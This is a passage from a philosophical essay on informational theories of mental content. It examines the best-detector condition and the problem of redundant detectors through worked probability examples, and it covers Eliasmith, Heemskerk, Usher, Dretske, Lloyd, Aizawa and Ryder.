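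The same neuron can look different from each perspective. H1, a visual neuron in the blowfly, responds to horizontal motion. Researchers recorded from it long enough to estimate the joint distribution of velocity and spike count, which shows how often each velocity occurs with each count. Plotting the average spike count for each velocity gives an S-shaped curve, but plotting the best estimate of velocity for each spike count gives a nearly straight line. Eliasmith wants researchers to keep using the observer's perspective too. By Bayes' rule, p(r|s) × p(s) = p(s|r) × p(r), so each perspective can be used to check the other.

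Artiga and Sebastián match these perspectives with Usher's two conditions, since one of each pair uses forward probabilities and the other uses backward ones. The match is misleading because both perspectives concern a single neuron and a range of stimuli. A researcher can study H1 from either perspective without recording from any other cell, but would have to record from other cells to find out whether H1 is the best detector of horizontal motion.

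Eliasmith's theory of content rests on the *statistical dependence hypothesis*. According to this hypothesis, a vehicle's "referent", or what it is about, is the set of causes on which the vehicle depends most strongly across all stimulus conditions, as measured by mutual information. Eliasmith uses "content" for the properties that a vehicle attributes to its referent. A vehicle usually depends most on the neurons that feed into it, so most of the brain's representations would be about the brain itself. To avoid this, Eliasmith (2005), in *Neurosemantics and Categories*, excludes as a referent anything that belongs to the computational description of the nervous system. Artiga and Sebastián reply that this still allows vehicles to refer to photons and face-like surfaces, which are outside the brain but closer to the vehicle than faces are. The exclusion also rules out too much, because some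 brain states do represent other brain states.

To explain error, Eliasmith adds that on a particular occasion, a vehicle is about whatever it depends on most under the conditions at the time. A quick series of stationary flashes can create an illusion of motion and make H1 fire. H1's activity is then about the flashes, but it still signals a velocity, because across all conditions H1 depends most on velocity. The fly has therefore misrepresented the flashes.

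All the comparisons so far are between causes, but Eliasmith compares vehicles to solve the disjunction problem. The problem is to explain why, if a cat sets off someone's "dog" vehicle, that vehicle doesn't represent dogs-or-this-cat. Eliasmith answers that, across all conditions, this cat has a stronger dependence with the person's "cat" vehicle than with the "dog" vehicle, so it cannot be the referent of the "dog" vehicle. This is a best-detector condition, and the answer works only if the person has a "cat" vehicle. If an animal had a state for dogs but none for foxes, the answer wouldn't explain why a state set off by both represents only dogs.

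Eliasmith could have answered without it. Suppose an animal's state occurs 90% of the time when a dog is present and 30% of the time when a fox is present. If dogs and foxes are equally common, the state occurs 60% of the time when either is present. Dogs are therefore a better cause than the mixed class, whether or not the animal has a separate state for foxes. The averaging that caused a problem for "mammal" helps here, because it counts against including occasional mistakes in a state's content.

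He also compares vehicles when he advises researchers to reconsider whether certain neurons are a "dog" vehicle if other vehicles turn out to have a stronger dependence with dogs. This is sensible advice for anyone looking for the brain's main dog detector, but it doesn't follow that a weaker detector represents something else or nothing. Unlike Usher's theory as Artiga and Sebastián state it, Eliasmith's hypothesis doesn't need the best-detector condition.

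### The maximal mutual information rule

Heemskerk (2024) argues in *How Informational Teleosemantics Works* that many neuroscientists already follow such a rule without stating it. Under this rule, which Heemskerk calls maxMI, a representation's content is the external item, from a limited set of candidates, that shares the most mutual information with it. If several items tie, they all belong to the content.

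Heemskerk uses the average form of mutual information, which adds up the pointwise values for every combination of internal and external states, each weighted by how often the combination occurs:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y)) ]

The average also takes account of the moments when a detector is silent, and this makes a large difference to MAMMAL. With each property treated as simply present or absent, the averages in bits are:

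| | DOG | MAMMAL |
|---|---|---|
| Is a dog present? | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Is any mammal present? | 0.16 | 0.64 |

DOG now represents dogs and MAMMAL represents mammals. This result requires comparing only the properties, so the best-detector condition is no longer needed to stop MAMMAL from representing dogs. MAMMAL is a poor guide to whether a dog is present because it often fires at other mammals, but its failure to fire is good evidence that no mammal is present.

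The result still depends on which candidates are considered. If the external variable has three values (dog, other mammal and neither), MAMMAL carries 0.646 bits about it, slightly more than the 0.644 bits it carries about whether any mammal is present. Dividing a variable more finely never reduces the information a detector carries about it, so without some limit on the candidates the rule would favour ever finer descriptions. Heemskerk limits them by function, meaning what a part of the brain contributes to some ability of the whole system. For a region involved in recognising faces, for example, the candidates are the items that could help explain how the animal recognises faces.

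Heemskerk's evidence that neuroscientists use the rule comes from their methods, such as the spike-triggered average. An experimenter records a neuron's responses to many random images and averages the images that made it fire. Schyns and colleagues did something similar with people. They showed people images of random noise, having falsely told them that some contained faces, and averaged the images in which people reported a face. The result looked like a face. For stimuli with a Gaussian distribution, and under some other mild conditions, the spike-triggered average gives the stimulus with which the neuron shares the most mutual information. When the stimuli are not Gaussian, the average can differ from that stimulus, and researchers treat the difference as a bias to correct.

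Other methods use mutual information explicitly. Researchers find a neuron's "maximally informative dimensions" by looking for the few features of a complicated stimulus that together share the most information with the neuron's response. Conditional mutual information measures how much information one feature adds about the response once another feature is known. If no other candidate adds any once a certain feature is known, none can share more information with the response than that feature does.

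Heemskerk contrasts this with theories on which any correlation the brain can exploit is enough for content. If neuroscientists held such a view, they could stop at the first stimulus that changed a neuron's firing rate, but they keep looking for the one that matters most.

This is good evidence about what neuroscientists look for, but weaker evidence about what they think representation is, because someone who only wanted to predict a neuron's firing would use the same methods. Pohl (2026) treats decoding models, information-theoretic analyses and other common techniques as ways of testing for sensitivity and the other three criteria, and a neuron can be sensitive to one feature while carrying more information about another. Heemskerk also concedes that some studies never check whether the rest of the brain can use the information they find. Egan goes further and argues that content plays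 no part in neuroscientific explanations of mental abilities. Heemskerk (2025) disputes this view in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*.

Even if Heemskerk is right about the rule, the rule does not require a unique detector. In each of these methods, the researcher chooses a neuron or group of neurons and then compares stimuli. If two neighbouring neurons produced the same spike-triggered average, maxMI would give them the same content, and neither would have to be the better detector.

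## The objection from several detectors for one property

Unlike the maximal mutual information rule, the best-detector condition never allows two vehicles in one brain to have the same content. Artiga and Sebastián argue that this is reason enough to reject the condition, because brains often contain pairs of vehicles that share content. Several repairs would allow both vehicles to have the same content, but each has a drawback.

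### Sight and sound

Their argument uses the example of a person who both sees and hears a moving object, and it has three premises:

1. A vehicle represents a property only if it is a better sign of that property than any other vehicle in the same brain.
2. No two vehicles can each be a better sign of the property than the other.
3. The visual network and the auditory network both represent the object's path.

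Premise 1 is the best-detector condition, and premise 2 is a fact about inequalities. Together they imply that at most one of the networks represents the path, so anyone who accepts premise 3 must reject premise 1.

Suppose that the object really is on a certain path 95% of the time when the visual network signals that path, and 90% of the time when the auditory network does. Only the visual network then represents the path. If the person moves somewhere darker and the visual figure drops to 85%, the auditory network represents the path instead, although the person's hearing has not changed. If both figures are 90%, neither network represents the path, because the condition requires a strictly better sign. Artiga and Sebastián describe a case of "maximal congruence", in which the networks provide the same information. This seems to be a tie, but they work through only the two unequal cases.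 They also paraphrase the condition as requiring that no other state be a better sign, which would let both networks represent the path in a tie, whereas the inequality they state lets neither do so.

Premise 3 needs support because defenders of the condition will deny it. Artiga and Sebastián point out that nervous systems often duplicate important functions, which is why losing the sight of one eye doesn't make a person blind. They also cite the intersensory redundancy hypothesis from developmental psychology, which holds that presenting the same information to two senses at once attracts attention and improves learning. In 2012 Bremner and colleagues applied this idea to four-month-old infants watching an object pass behind a screen. If sight and sound both specify the object's path, the infants should more easily perceive one continuous movement. Artiga and Sebastián leave the truth of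 the hypothesis to experiments and argue only that a definition of representation shouldn't rule it out in advance.

This doesn't quite establish premise 3, because the hypothesis is about information. A defender could accept that both networks carry information about the path, and that having both helps the infant, but still hold that only one of them represents it.

The networks' mistakes are better evidence that both represent the path. If an echo makes an object moving left sound as if it is moving right, we would naturally say that the visual network is right about the path and the auditory network is wrong. A state can't be wrong about the path unless it represents the path. If only the visual network represents it, the two networks' states don't conflict.

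### Does Usher hold the condition?

In a related paper, *Information and Metacognition*, Sebastián and Artiga attribute the same pair of inequalities to Usher and argue that they cannot handle metarepresentations, which are representations of other representations. In a published comment on that paper, the philosopher Rosa Cao objects that Usher never joined the inequalities into one theory. On Cao's reading, Usher offers two schemes, each complete on its own and fixing its own kind of content: an "external scheme", which uses the best-cause condition, and an "internal scheme", which uses the best-detector condition.

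If Cao is right, the path can be the external content of both networks, and the objection applies only to internal content. Even there it is less troubling, because it is unsurprising if the internal scheme picks out only one brain state. As Cao describes it, someone specifies an object beforehand and uses the scheme to find which of several competing brain states best predicts the object's presence.

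Sebastián and Artiga replied that Cao might be right about Usher. In the later journal version, *Can Informational Theories account for Metarepresentation?*, they still join the inequalities. They think the joint theory probably better captures Usher's insights, along with the views of Eliasmith and Rupert, and they add that their reasoning doesn't depend on this interpretation. That is fair for the argument about metarepresentation, since they test each inequality separately as well as both together, but it would not be fair for the argument about sight and sound, which relies entirely on the best-detector inequality, because Rupert's theory doesn't contain that inequality.

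Usher's later summary gives Cao some support. In the 2004 comment, Usher says that a mental token represents the item with which it shares the most mutual information, which is a comparison among items. Usher compares mental states only in a remark about which probabilities to use for which purpose. The argument from sight and sound is therefore a good one against the joint theory, but it may not apply to Usher's view.

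### Colours with the same effect

Artiga and Sebastián pair this argument with the one about physically different colours that produce the same state in the visual cortex, which are called metamers. Suppose that a vehicle in the visual cortex occurs at 90% of sightings of one colour and 89% of sightings of its metamer, and that it is the brain's best sign of the first colour. According to the joint theory, it represents the first colour alone. Every time the metamer sets it off, the person makes a mistake, however common the metamer is. Artiga and Sebastián think that the vehicle's content is obviously both colours, one or the other. (They assume that colours are ways in which surfaces reflect light. Someone who thinks of colours as looks could say that there is only one colour here.)

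The number of detectors makes no difference here. If this were the brain's only vehicle, it would automatically meet the best-detector condition, but it would still represent only one of the two colours.

### A second dog detector

Redundant detectors can also belong to a single sense. Suppose that the brain with the DOG and MAMMAL populations also has a population called DOG2, which fires at 85% of dogs, compared with 80% for DOG, and otherwise exactly as often as DOG. Dogs are still in view at 10% of moments, other mammals at 20% and neither at 70%, so

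P(dog|DOG2) = (0.1 × 0.85) / (0.1 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.01) = 0.085 / 0.112 ≈ 0.76

DOG's figure was about 0.75. DOG2 is a slightly better sign of dogs, so DOG no longer represents them. DOG can't represent anything else either, because dogs are still its best cause. It has therefore lost its content, although its cells, connections and responses to every kind of animal haven't changed. If an injury destroyed DOG2, DOG would get its content back.

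Cao suggests that this kind of dependence provides a better objection to such theories than metarepresentation does. Many people think a vehicle's content should depend only on the relationship between the vehicle and its target. When content depends on relative strength, changes that seem irrelevant to that relationship can alter or remove the content.

If combinations of vehicles also count as vehicles, DOG2 loses its content too. Suppose that, given what is in view, the two populations fire independently. They then fire together for 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68 of dogs, but for only 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01 of other mammals. The table compares the single populations with three combinations, calculated the same way.

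| What occurs | Dog | Other mammal | Neither | P(dog given that it occurs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOG fires | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| DOG2 fires | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.76 |
| DOG and DOG2 both fire | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.97 |
| DOG and MAMMAL both fire | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.0002 | 0.81 |
| DOG or DOG2 fires, or both | 0.97 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.65 |

When DOG and DOG2 both fire, a dog is present 97% of the time, because the two seldom raise a false alarm together. Dogs are also the best cause of their firing together. So the joint firing represents dogs, and neither population does so by itself. The same problem arises for DOG even without DOG2, because the joint firing of DOG and MAMMAL is a better sign of dogs than the firing of DOG alone.

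Adding a third independent population just like DOG raises the probability that a dog is present when all of them fire from 0.97 to 0.996. With ten such populations, a dog is almost certain to be present when all ten fire, but they all fire at only about 11% of dogs (0.8 to the tenth power). The combination of ten would then be the only vehicle that represented dogs, even though it would miss nearly nine in ten of them.

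These figures depend on the populations being independent. If DOG2 fired whenever DOG did, their joint firing would be no better a sign of dogs than DOG's firing. Cells that share inputs also share some of their errors, so the gain in a real brain would usually be smaller.

Larger combinations can be better signs even when the detectors aren't independent. When DOG fires, the rest of the brain can be in many different states. P(dog|DOG) is the average of the probabilities of a dog given DOG and each of those states, weighted by how often each state occurs when DOG fires. Unless these probabilities are all equal, at least one is higher than P(dog|DOG). The best sign of a dog will therefore be some state of the whole brain, which may be so specific that it never occurs twice. For the same reason, mammals in general couldn't be a better cause of MAMMAL than every kind of mammal.

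Dan Ryder, the other commentator on *Information and Metacognition*, makes a matching point about contents, illustrated earlier by the example of dogs in daylight. Ryder concludes that purely informational principles always allow a better candidate for a state's content than what it actually represents, unless a theorist excludes the better candidates by stipulation. The best-detector condition generally allows a better vehicle as well.

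A theorist can't exclude combinations of vehicles from the comparison without also excluding DOG, which is itself a combination of many cells. Sebastián and Artiga give a similar answer to the objection that one of their proposed contents, the joint occurrence of two brain states, is only a conjunction. They point out that their opponents' preferred content, a red moving object, is a conjunction too. So the theory needs a principle for deciding which combinations to count, and the probabilities don't provide one.

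### Ties and near-ties

An obvious repair is to let several vehicles represent the same property if they are equally good signs of it. Artiga and Sebastián consider this idea, which extends Rupert's treatment of ties between causes. To deal with cases like jade, Rupert amended his account so that a term refers to several natural kinds at once if their success rates are equal or roughly equal, no other kind has a substantially higher rate, and the kinds below them have substantially lower rates.

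Their extension replaces "greater than" with "at least as great as", which helps only with exact ties. DOG and DOG2 are not exactly tied, so DOG would still have no content. Rupert's "roughly equal" is more useful. With a tolerance of 0.05, both populations would represent dogs, provided that their joint firing, at 0.97, did not count as a rival.

Even so, redundant detectors don't have to be nearly equal. Sight may be a much better guide to an object's path than hearing, but the auditory network could still represent the path. Rupert's requirement of a gap is also a problem. If five detectors of dogs scored 0.76, 0.73, 0.70, 0.67 and 0.64, no clear gap would separate a leading group from the rest, so the amendment wouldn't apply and only the first detector would represent dogs.

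Artiga and Sebastián also argue that equal probabilities don't show that two vehicles share a content, because one of them might often be wrong. Suppose a sheep has a state, WOLF, that makes it run away. In 1,000 moments, a dog is in view for 100 and a wolf for 25. WOLF occurs at 80% of each, so at 80 dog moments and 20 wolf moments. The sheep's DOG state also occurs at 80 of the dog moments, and at 20 of the 100 moments when a fox is in view. A dog is therefore present for 80% of the occurrences of each state. But WOLF presumably represents wolves, so the sheep is wrong four out of five times when it runs.

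Allowing ties between causes would let WOLF represent both wolves and dogs, the same problem that arose with the predator's state for bees. But if the theory still requires a single best cause, and wolves set off WOLF slightly more reliably than dogs do, then WOLF represents only wolves, however good a sign of dogs it is. A tolerance that applies only between detectors therefore avoids this objection. It improves on the strict condition, but it helps only when the detectors are about equally good and someone has already settled which combinations to ignore.

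### Thresholds

A theorist could also set a minimum standard instead of ranking detectors. A vehicle would represent its best cause as long as P(S|R) was high enough, and any number of vehicles could qualify.

The usual complaint is that any such standard is arbitrary. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, ask why the minimum should be 0.95 and not 0.949. Sebastián and Artiga think that anything below Dretske's standard of 1 would seem arbitrary, and the abstract of *A statistical referential theory of content* presents avoiding arbitrary criteria as an advantage of comparing probabilities. The complaint is not decisive, because mountains exist even though the height at which a hill becomes one is arbitrary.

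A more serious problem is that no standard gives the right results. The vulnerable animal's alarm state in Usher's example represents predators, even though a predator is present for only 19% of its occurrences on the numbers used earlier. MAMMAL should not represent dogs, but a dog is present for 33% of its firings. Any minimum low enough for the alarm state to represent predators would therefore also make MAMMAL represent dogs.

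A minimum also makes content depend on how common the represented thing is. If half the dogs disappeared and nothing replaced them, P(dog|DOG) would fall from 0.75 to 0.59 and P(dog|DOG2) from 0.76 to 0.61. With a minimum of 0.7, DOG and DOG2 would both lose their content. Artiga and Sebastián object that killing some bees could change what an animal's state means. This objection failed against a ranking of detectors, but it succeeds against a minimum.

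A better test would require a vehicle to make what it represents at least 5 times as probable as usual, but then no vehicle could represent anything present more than a fifth of the time. The test gives the right result for all four vehicles. The alarm state makes a predator 19 times as probable, DOG and DOG2 each make a dog about 7.5 times as probable, and MAMMAL makes a dog only 3.3 times as probable. But a mammal is in view at 30% of moments, and no probability can exceed 1, so nothing can make a mammal more than 3.3 times as probable, and no vehicle could represent mammals.

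### Comparing only vehicles with the same role

Perhaps the best-detector condition should apply only among vehicles that do the same job. The visual and auditory networks would then not count against each other, because they belong to different senses. This restriction doesn't help DOG if DOG2 is next to it and feeds the same later stages. It may not help with sight and sound either. If a vehicle's job depends on what its activity contributes to, both networks have the same job, which is to help the person perceive a single continuous path.

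The theory also can't describe the job as detecting dogs, since that would assume the content it is meant to explain. Sebastián and Artiga find the same circularity in Eliasmith's rule that a vehicle cannot refer to anything in the computational description of the nervous system. If computations operate on representations, as many philosophers think, applying the rule requires already knowing which brain states are representations and how their contents are related. An account of biological function might define jobs without this circularity, but that account would then explain much of how content is fixed.

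Cao's phrase "competing brain states" suggests a more promising restriction, which is to apply the condition only to alternatives that never occur together. For example, someone who sorts pictures into dogs and cats gives one answer for each picture, and it makes sense to ask which answer is the better sign of a dog. DOG and DOG2 often fire together, so both could represent dogs, and the networks for sight and sound could both represent the path. But DOG and MAMMAL also fire together for most dogs, so the restricted condition would no longer compare them. MAMMAL would then represent dogs again, which the condition was meant to prevent.

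### Treating the group as one vehicle

If DOG and DOG2 together form a single vehicle, there is only one detector of dogs. Grouping them this way is natural, since neuroscientists already treat large populations of cells as vehicles. But it isn't obvious when the group as a whole counts as active.

One option is to count the group as active when either population fires. The group then detects 97% of dogs, but it combines the false alarms of both populations, so a dog is present only 65% of the times it is active. That would make the group a worse sign of dogs than either population, and the best-detector condition would again assign the content to DOG2. The other option is to count the group as active only when both populations fire. The group is then an excellent sign of dogs, but for 29% of dogs exactly one population fires. In those cases, a dog detector is responding to a dog in view,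 yet nothing in the brain represents a dog.

A theorist could group cells by how the rest of the brain uses them. For Eliasmith (2005), content depends partly on neural decoders, which define how later stages transform a vehicle's activity. Cells that later stages decode together would then belong to the same group. This is a better reason for grouping cells than the fact that their combination is a good sign of dogs, but it doesn't follow from the two inequalities.

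Grouping works less well for sight and sound. When an echo misleads a person's hearing, the person seems to have two conflicting representations, and a single vehicle cannot conflict with itself. Grouping also implies, oddly, that going blind would give the auditory network a content for the first time. While the person can see, only the combined vehicle represents the object's path, and the auditory network alone represents nothing. If the person goes blind, the auditory network becomes the best remaining detector and so acquires a content.

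### Giving the detectors finer contents

Two detectors that seem to have the same content might really have different, more specific contents. Suppose that half the dogs are large and half are small. DOG fires at 90% of large dogs and 70% of small ones, while DOG2 fires at 75% of large dogs and 95% of small ones. Overall, they still fire at 80% and 85% of dogs. But a large dog is present for 42% of DOG's firings and a small dog for 33%, and for DOG2 these figures are reversed. If large dogs and small dogs are on the list of candidates, DOG represents large dogs, DOG2 represents small ones, and both detectors meet both conditions.

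This solution leaves no vehicle that represents dogs in general. Small dogs account for 44% of DOG's firings at dogs, and all of these now count as errors. If the animal runs away from every dog, whichever population fires, it is hard to see what calling these firings errors explains. The solution also requires DOG and DOG2 to differ in which kinds of dog they tend to fire at. If one simply fired more often than the other at every kind of dog, there would be no narrower contents to assign them.

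For sight and sound, one network would represent the path as seen and the other the path as heard. Usher rules out such contents. In a passage that Ryder quotes, Usher excludes a glimpse of a dog in the dark on the grounds that concepts represent objects, "not objects-under-a-situation". Without that exclusion, the theory would also have to allow contents such as dogs in daylight.

Another reason to think that the networks share some content is that, if one represented only the seen path and the other only the heard path, both could be correct when they indicated opposite directions, and their agreement would be just a coincidence of two different facts. The visual network may well represent other things too, such as the object's colour, but both networks can still represent where the object is going.

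### Dropping the condition

The simplest reply is to give up the best-detector condition. Rupert's theory and the maximal mutual information rule never included it, and Eliasmith's statistical dependence hypothesis doesn't need it, so the objection refutes none of the three. On Cao's reading, it doesn't refute Usher's external scheme either. Without the condition, both networks can represent the path, and DOG and DOG2 can both represent dogs. Their joint firing can also represent dogs, as can the joint firing of many larger groups, but this isn't a problem if one vehicle's having a content doesn't prevent another from having it too.

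A theory can explain what a representation is about without explaining which states are representations, so it need not settle whether one brain has so many representations of dogs, odd as that may still seem. Artiga and Sebastián call the task of identifying representations "metasemantic" and argue that information alone is not enough for it, because almost anything with causes and effects carries information about something. If they are right, we need some other principle to determine whether the joint firing of ten populations is a representation at all, with or without the best-detector condition.

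Ryder imagines a world in which almost every moving object is red, so that a state for motion and a state for red moving objects nearly always occur together. Ryder suggests that a defender of the joint theory could call this redundant representation and ask what distinguishes the two states. But the joint theory doesn't allow redundant representation, so only someone who has dropped or relaxed the best-detector condition can give this answer.

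The drawback is that MAMMAL again represents dogs, since dogs are its best cause. Heemskerk's rule avoids this result, given a suitable list of candidates, but Rupert's theory and Usher's external scheme do not.

Another difficulty, the distality problem, is explaining why a state represents a dog and not something nearer in the causal chain, such as a pattern on the retina. Roche and Sober examine eight basic theories, including the best-cause condition, and 240 hybrids, all of which fix content using only probabilities and causal relations. Some can solve the disjunction problem and some the distality problem, but none can solve both.

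The best-cause condition handles disjunctions well but has trouble with distality. Suppose dogs affect DOG only through a retinal pattern, which 90% of dogs produce. DOG fires for 88% of the occurrences of the pattern and for 8% of the dogs that don't produce it. It therefore fires for 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.08 = 80% of dogs, as before. The pattern is a more reliable cause of DOG than dogs are, so the condition implies that DOG represents the pattern.

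None of Roche and Sober's theories compares detectors, and adding the best-detector condition probably wouldn't help. Some cell closer to the eye is probably a better sign of the retinal pattern than DOG is, so the condition would stop DOG from representing the pattern. But the pattern would still be DOG's best cause, so DOG couldn't represent dogs either and would have no content.

Sometimes the system has no better detector to rule out the wrong content. Sebastián and Artiga describe a system with only three vehicles, one for red, one for motion and one for red moving objects. The first two occurring together cause the third more reliably than red moving objects do. No other vehicle is a better sign that the first two are occurring together, so the joint theory implies that the third vehicle represents the other two vehicles and not the object.

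## Theories on which several detectors together fix the content

Dretske, in his later work, and the philosophers Dan Lloyd and Dan Ryder proposed that a state has its content partly because several detectors feed into it. Under the best-detector condition, by contrast, a second detector can only take content away from the first.

They hoped this would help with the distality problem. The blog post *Hearing eardrums, a problem for informational semantics?* recounts how Dretske raised this problem in 1981 by asking why we hear a doorbell and not the vibration of our eardrums.

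### Dretske: two ways to detect a snake

In 1986 Dretske suggested that what an internal state represents depends partly on how many routes lead to it from the object, and *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* (Garson) defends this view. Dretske admits that if a creature has only one detection mechanism, such as the internal magnet some bacteria use to detect north, nothing determines whether its state represents the distant object or something nearer in the causal chain.

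Suppose that a kangaroo rat can detect rattlesnakes by sight or by sound. A pattern on its retina is enough to cause state R, and so is the sound of a rattle. R is no more about the pattern than about the sound, so it can't be about either. The obvious remaining candidate is the snake.

Suppose, for illustration, that a snake produces the pattern in 60% of encounters and, independently, the rattle in 60%, and that nothing else produces either. R then occurs in 84% of encounters with snakes. A snake is present every time R occurs, but the pattern is present only 71% of the time (0.60 / 0.84), as is the rattle. If the rat relied on sight alone, both the snake and the pattern would be present every time R occurred.

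This argument works only with backward probabilities. With forward probabilities, the best-cause condition would still favour the stimuli at the senses, because R occurs whenever there is a pattern or a rattle but for only 84% of snakes.

Dretske must also rule out the disjunction "pattern or rattle," which is true every time R occurs. If a stick sometimes produces the pattern, the disjunction is even more probable than the snake when R occurs. His answer relies on learning. The rat may come to associate a smell with snakes, and later something else, so no finite list of stimuli stays correct over time. Garson thinks such a list isn't correct even at a single moment, because the mechanism's function is to produce R in response to whatever stimuli the rat has learned to use.

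Ryder (2006), in *On thinking of kinds*, is not persuaded that functions of this kind are enough for an animal to represent the snake itself. If detecting snakes helped the animal's ancestors, so did responding to the local signs they used to detect snakes. Ryder reports that Dretske, in correspondence, agreed that his theory had difficulty accounting for the representation of anything distal.

The appeal to learning works only for animals that can add new cues. Fodor also argued that an open-ended list of stimuli can't be a content because it can't figure in a law. Ryder (2009) points out in *Problems of representation II* that this argument works for beliefs, which almost any evidence can prompt, but not for hardwired perception. If an animal has two fixed channels, we need some other reason to say that its state represents the snake rather than the stimuli. Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving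 the World Outside*, proposes choosing the least disjunctive of a state's normal causes as its content. Garson thinks this gives the right answer but is ad hoc.

### Lloyd's three conditions

Lloyd turned the idea of several channels into a formal condition in the 1989 book *Simple Minds*. As Aizawa (1994), in *Lloyd's Dialectical Theory of Representation*, sets it out, a state R is a representation if it meets three conditions:

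1. Multiple channels: R depends on at least two input events happening together. R might be the output of an AND-gate, which fires only when all its inputs do, or of a device that goes by majority rule.
2. Convergence: there are single events in the world on which all of those inputs depend. R represents whichever of these events is most probable given R, and a tie makes R ambiguous.
3. Uptake: R can cause another representation or some noticeable behaviour.

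Lloyd illustrates the conditions with an imaginary device called Squint, which lives on a plane and has to move towards light to survive. Squint has two light sensors whose fields of view cross, overlapping in one region. Both sensors feed an AND-gate, and when the gate fires, Squint moves forward. Each sensor occasionally fires in the dark, independently of the other.

Suppose a light is present in the overlap 10% of the time and never anywhere else. Each sensor fires for 90% of lights and during 1% of dark moments.

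| Signal | Fires at lights | Fires in the dark | P(light given signal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.91 |
| Both sensors | 0.81 | 0.0001 | 0.999 |
| Either sensor | 0.99 | 0.0199 | 0.85 |

The AND-gate almost eliminates false alarms, but it misses 19% of lights, while a single sensor misses 10%. A gate that fired when either sensor did, like the kangaroo rat's state, would miss only 1% but would raise more false alarms. Joint firing was a problem for the best-detector condition, but it is Lloyd's reason for having two sensors.

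The gate can also fire when two lights are outside the overlap, one in each sensor's separate field. Lloyd counts this as an error. A pair of lights is not a single natural event, whereas conception, pregnancy and birth are parts of the single event of reproduction. A pair is also less likely than a single light. If each outer region has a light 10% of the time, independently, both have one only 1% of the time.

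The second condition brings back a kind of uniqueness, because R represents the single event that is most probable given R. This resembles the best-cause condition, except that it ranks events by P(S|R) instead of P(R|S), which favors common events. The condition doesn't limit how many detectors can represent the same event, so a second AND-gate with inputs from the same two sensors would also represent the light.

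An unexpected problem with Lloyd's definition of "depends" is that a few more false alarms can stop a sensor from meeting it. R makes S more probable exactly when S makes R more probable, so Lloyd needs a way to tell which depends on which. The rule is that R depends on S if P(S|R) is greater than P(R|S). By Bayes' rule, this is true exactly when S is more common than R. Squint's sensors each fire at 9.9% of moments, just under the 10% at which there is a light. If they fired at 2% of dark moments instead of 1%, they would fire at 10.8% of all moments. They would then no longer depend on light, and Squint would fail Lloyd's own test.

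### Aizawa's objections

Aizawa raises four problems for the theory. The first is that a row of dominoes can meet all three conditions. One domino knocks over two others, and a fourth falls only if both of those do. The fourth starts a further row, and the last domino in that row switches on a motor that moves the box containing the dominoes. Some dominoes must occasionally fail to fall, or Lloyd's rule would not determine which fall depends on which. The fall of the fourth domino is a sign that the first one fell, but surely it doesn't represent anything. The objection doesn't depend on the fourth domino being an AND-gate, because it wouldn't be a representation if it were an OR-gate either.

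The second problem is about the AND-gate itself. Lloyd's main reason for wanting two channels is that they make detection more reliable, but adding a channel does not always do that, and a single channel can be as reliable as two. Aizawa imagines that Squint has lost a sensor, and that a surgeon can either split the remaining channel into two noisier ones or improve it. Splitting it restores multiple channels, but if each new channel fires for 40% of lights and in 5% of dark moments, a light is present 88% of the time when both fire, down from 91% with the single channel. If the surgeon instead keeps the single channel and reduces its false alarms to 1 in 9,000 dark moments, it becomes exactly as trustworthy as Squint's original pair and misses fewer lights.

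Aizawa makes the same point with a person who is deaf in one ear but can still follow a conversation or describe a trumpet solo. The working ear seems to be a single channel. Lloyd could count the many neurons behind the eardrum as separate channels, but they converge on the eardrum's vibrations, so the person would represent those and not the trumpet. This case is less of a problem for Dretske's version, because many different vibrations can lead to the same "trumpet" state, so no particular vibration has to be present when the state occurs.

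The third problem is that Lloyd's theory doesn't pick out a specific enough content. Part of this is the distality problem. Aizawa argues that, given that the gate has fired, light passing from the overlap to the sensors is more probable than a light in the overlap. It can't be more probable, since light can't come from the overlap unless there is a light there. But if nothing ever blocks the light, the two are equally probable, and by Lloyd's rule a tie makes the representation ambiguous. The theory then still fails to explain why Squint represents the light, as it was meant to.

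Combining the detectors with an AND-gate makes the problem worse. Dretske's argument works because neither the snake's pattern nor its rattle is necessary for the kangaroo rat's state. If the state occurred only when the rat both saw and heard a snake, both stimuli would be necessary and would be present every time, just like the snake.

Two channels also don't guarantee a narrower target. Lloyd says a Squint with one sensor can't single out any particular event in its field of view. But if a Squint's two sensors share that same field, it meets the conditions and is no more selective than the one-sensor version.

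The other part of the problem is which property of the light the state represents. A lit bulb also gives off heat and has mass. Lloyd replies that only light affects the sensors, but that is a fact about causal laws, and Lloyd's theory uses only probabilities. When a compass needle moves, it becomes more probable that a magnet is nearby, but also more probable that a massive object is nearby.

Choosing the most probable event doesn't help much, because given any signal, a nearby physical object is at least as probable as a nearby bird. If the theory compares only narrow descriptions, it may select the most conspicuous case. In Aizawa's example, a version of Squint that hunts cardinals might represent only large males two feet away. It would then be mistaken whenever it caught and ate a female. A device with one sensor would have the same difficulty, so this part of the objection doesn't depend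 on the AND-gate.

Aizawa's fourth problem is about error, and it follows from the third. Aizawa says that if R represents something nearer than the light, even a light in the overlap counts as an error. But whenever such a light sets off the gate, the nearer event has happened too, so R would be accurate. The problem is instead that too little would count as an error. If R represented light reaching both sensors, it would be accurate even when two separate lights set it off, which Lloyd wanted to call a mistake. And if the two sensors shared the same field, no light outside the overlap could set off either one, so mistakes of that kind could not happen, although both sensors could still misfire in the dark.

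### Ryder: the common source of several signs

Ryder's theory is based on why the inputs to a cell go together, not on which event is most probable. The theory, called SINBAD (for "a Set of INteracting Backpropagating Dendrites"), concerns pyramidal cells, the most common type of neuron in the cerebral cortex. A neuron receives its inputs through branching structures called dendrites. According to the theory, the main dendrites of a pyramidal cell keep adjusting their connections until they all contribute equally to the cell's output.

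Suppose a cell has two main dendrites, one receiving a signal from a detector of green balls and the other from a detector of whistles. When a ball and a whistle occur together, each dendrite might contribute 40 units. If the next ball comes without a whistle, one dendrite contributes 40 and the other nothing. Their contributions can never come to match consistently, because balls and whistles are unrelated. If one dendrite also receives signals about beaks and the other about feathers, those connections strengthen and the others fade.

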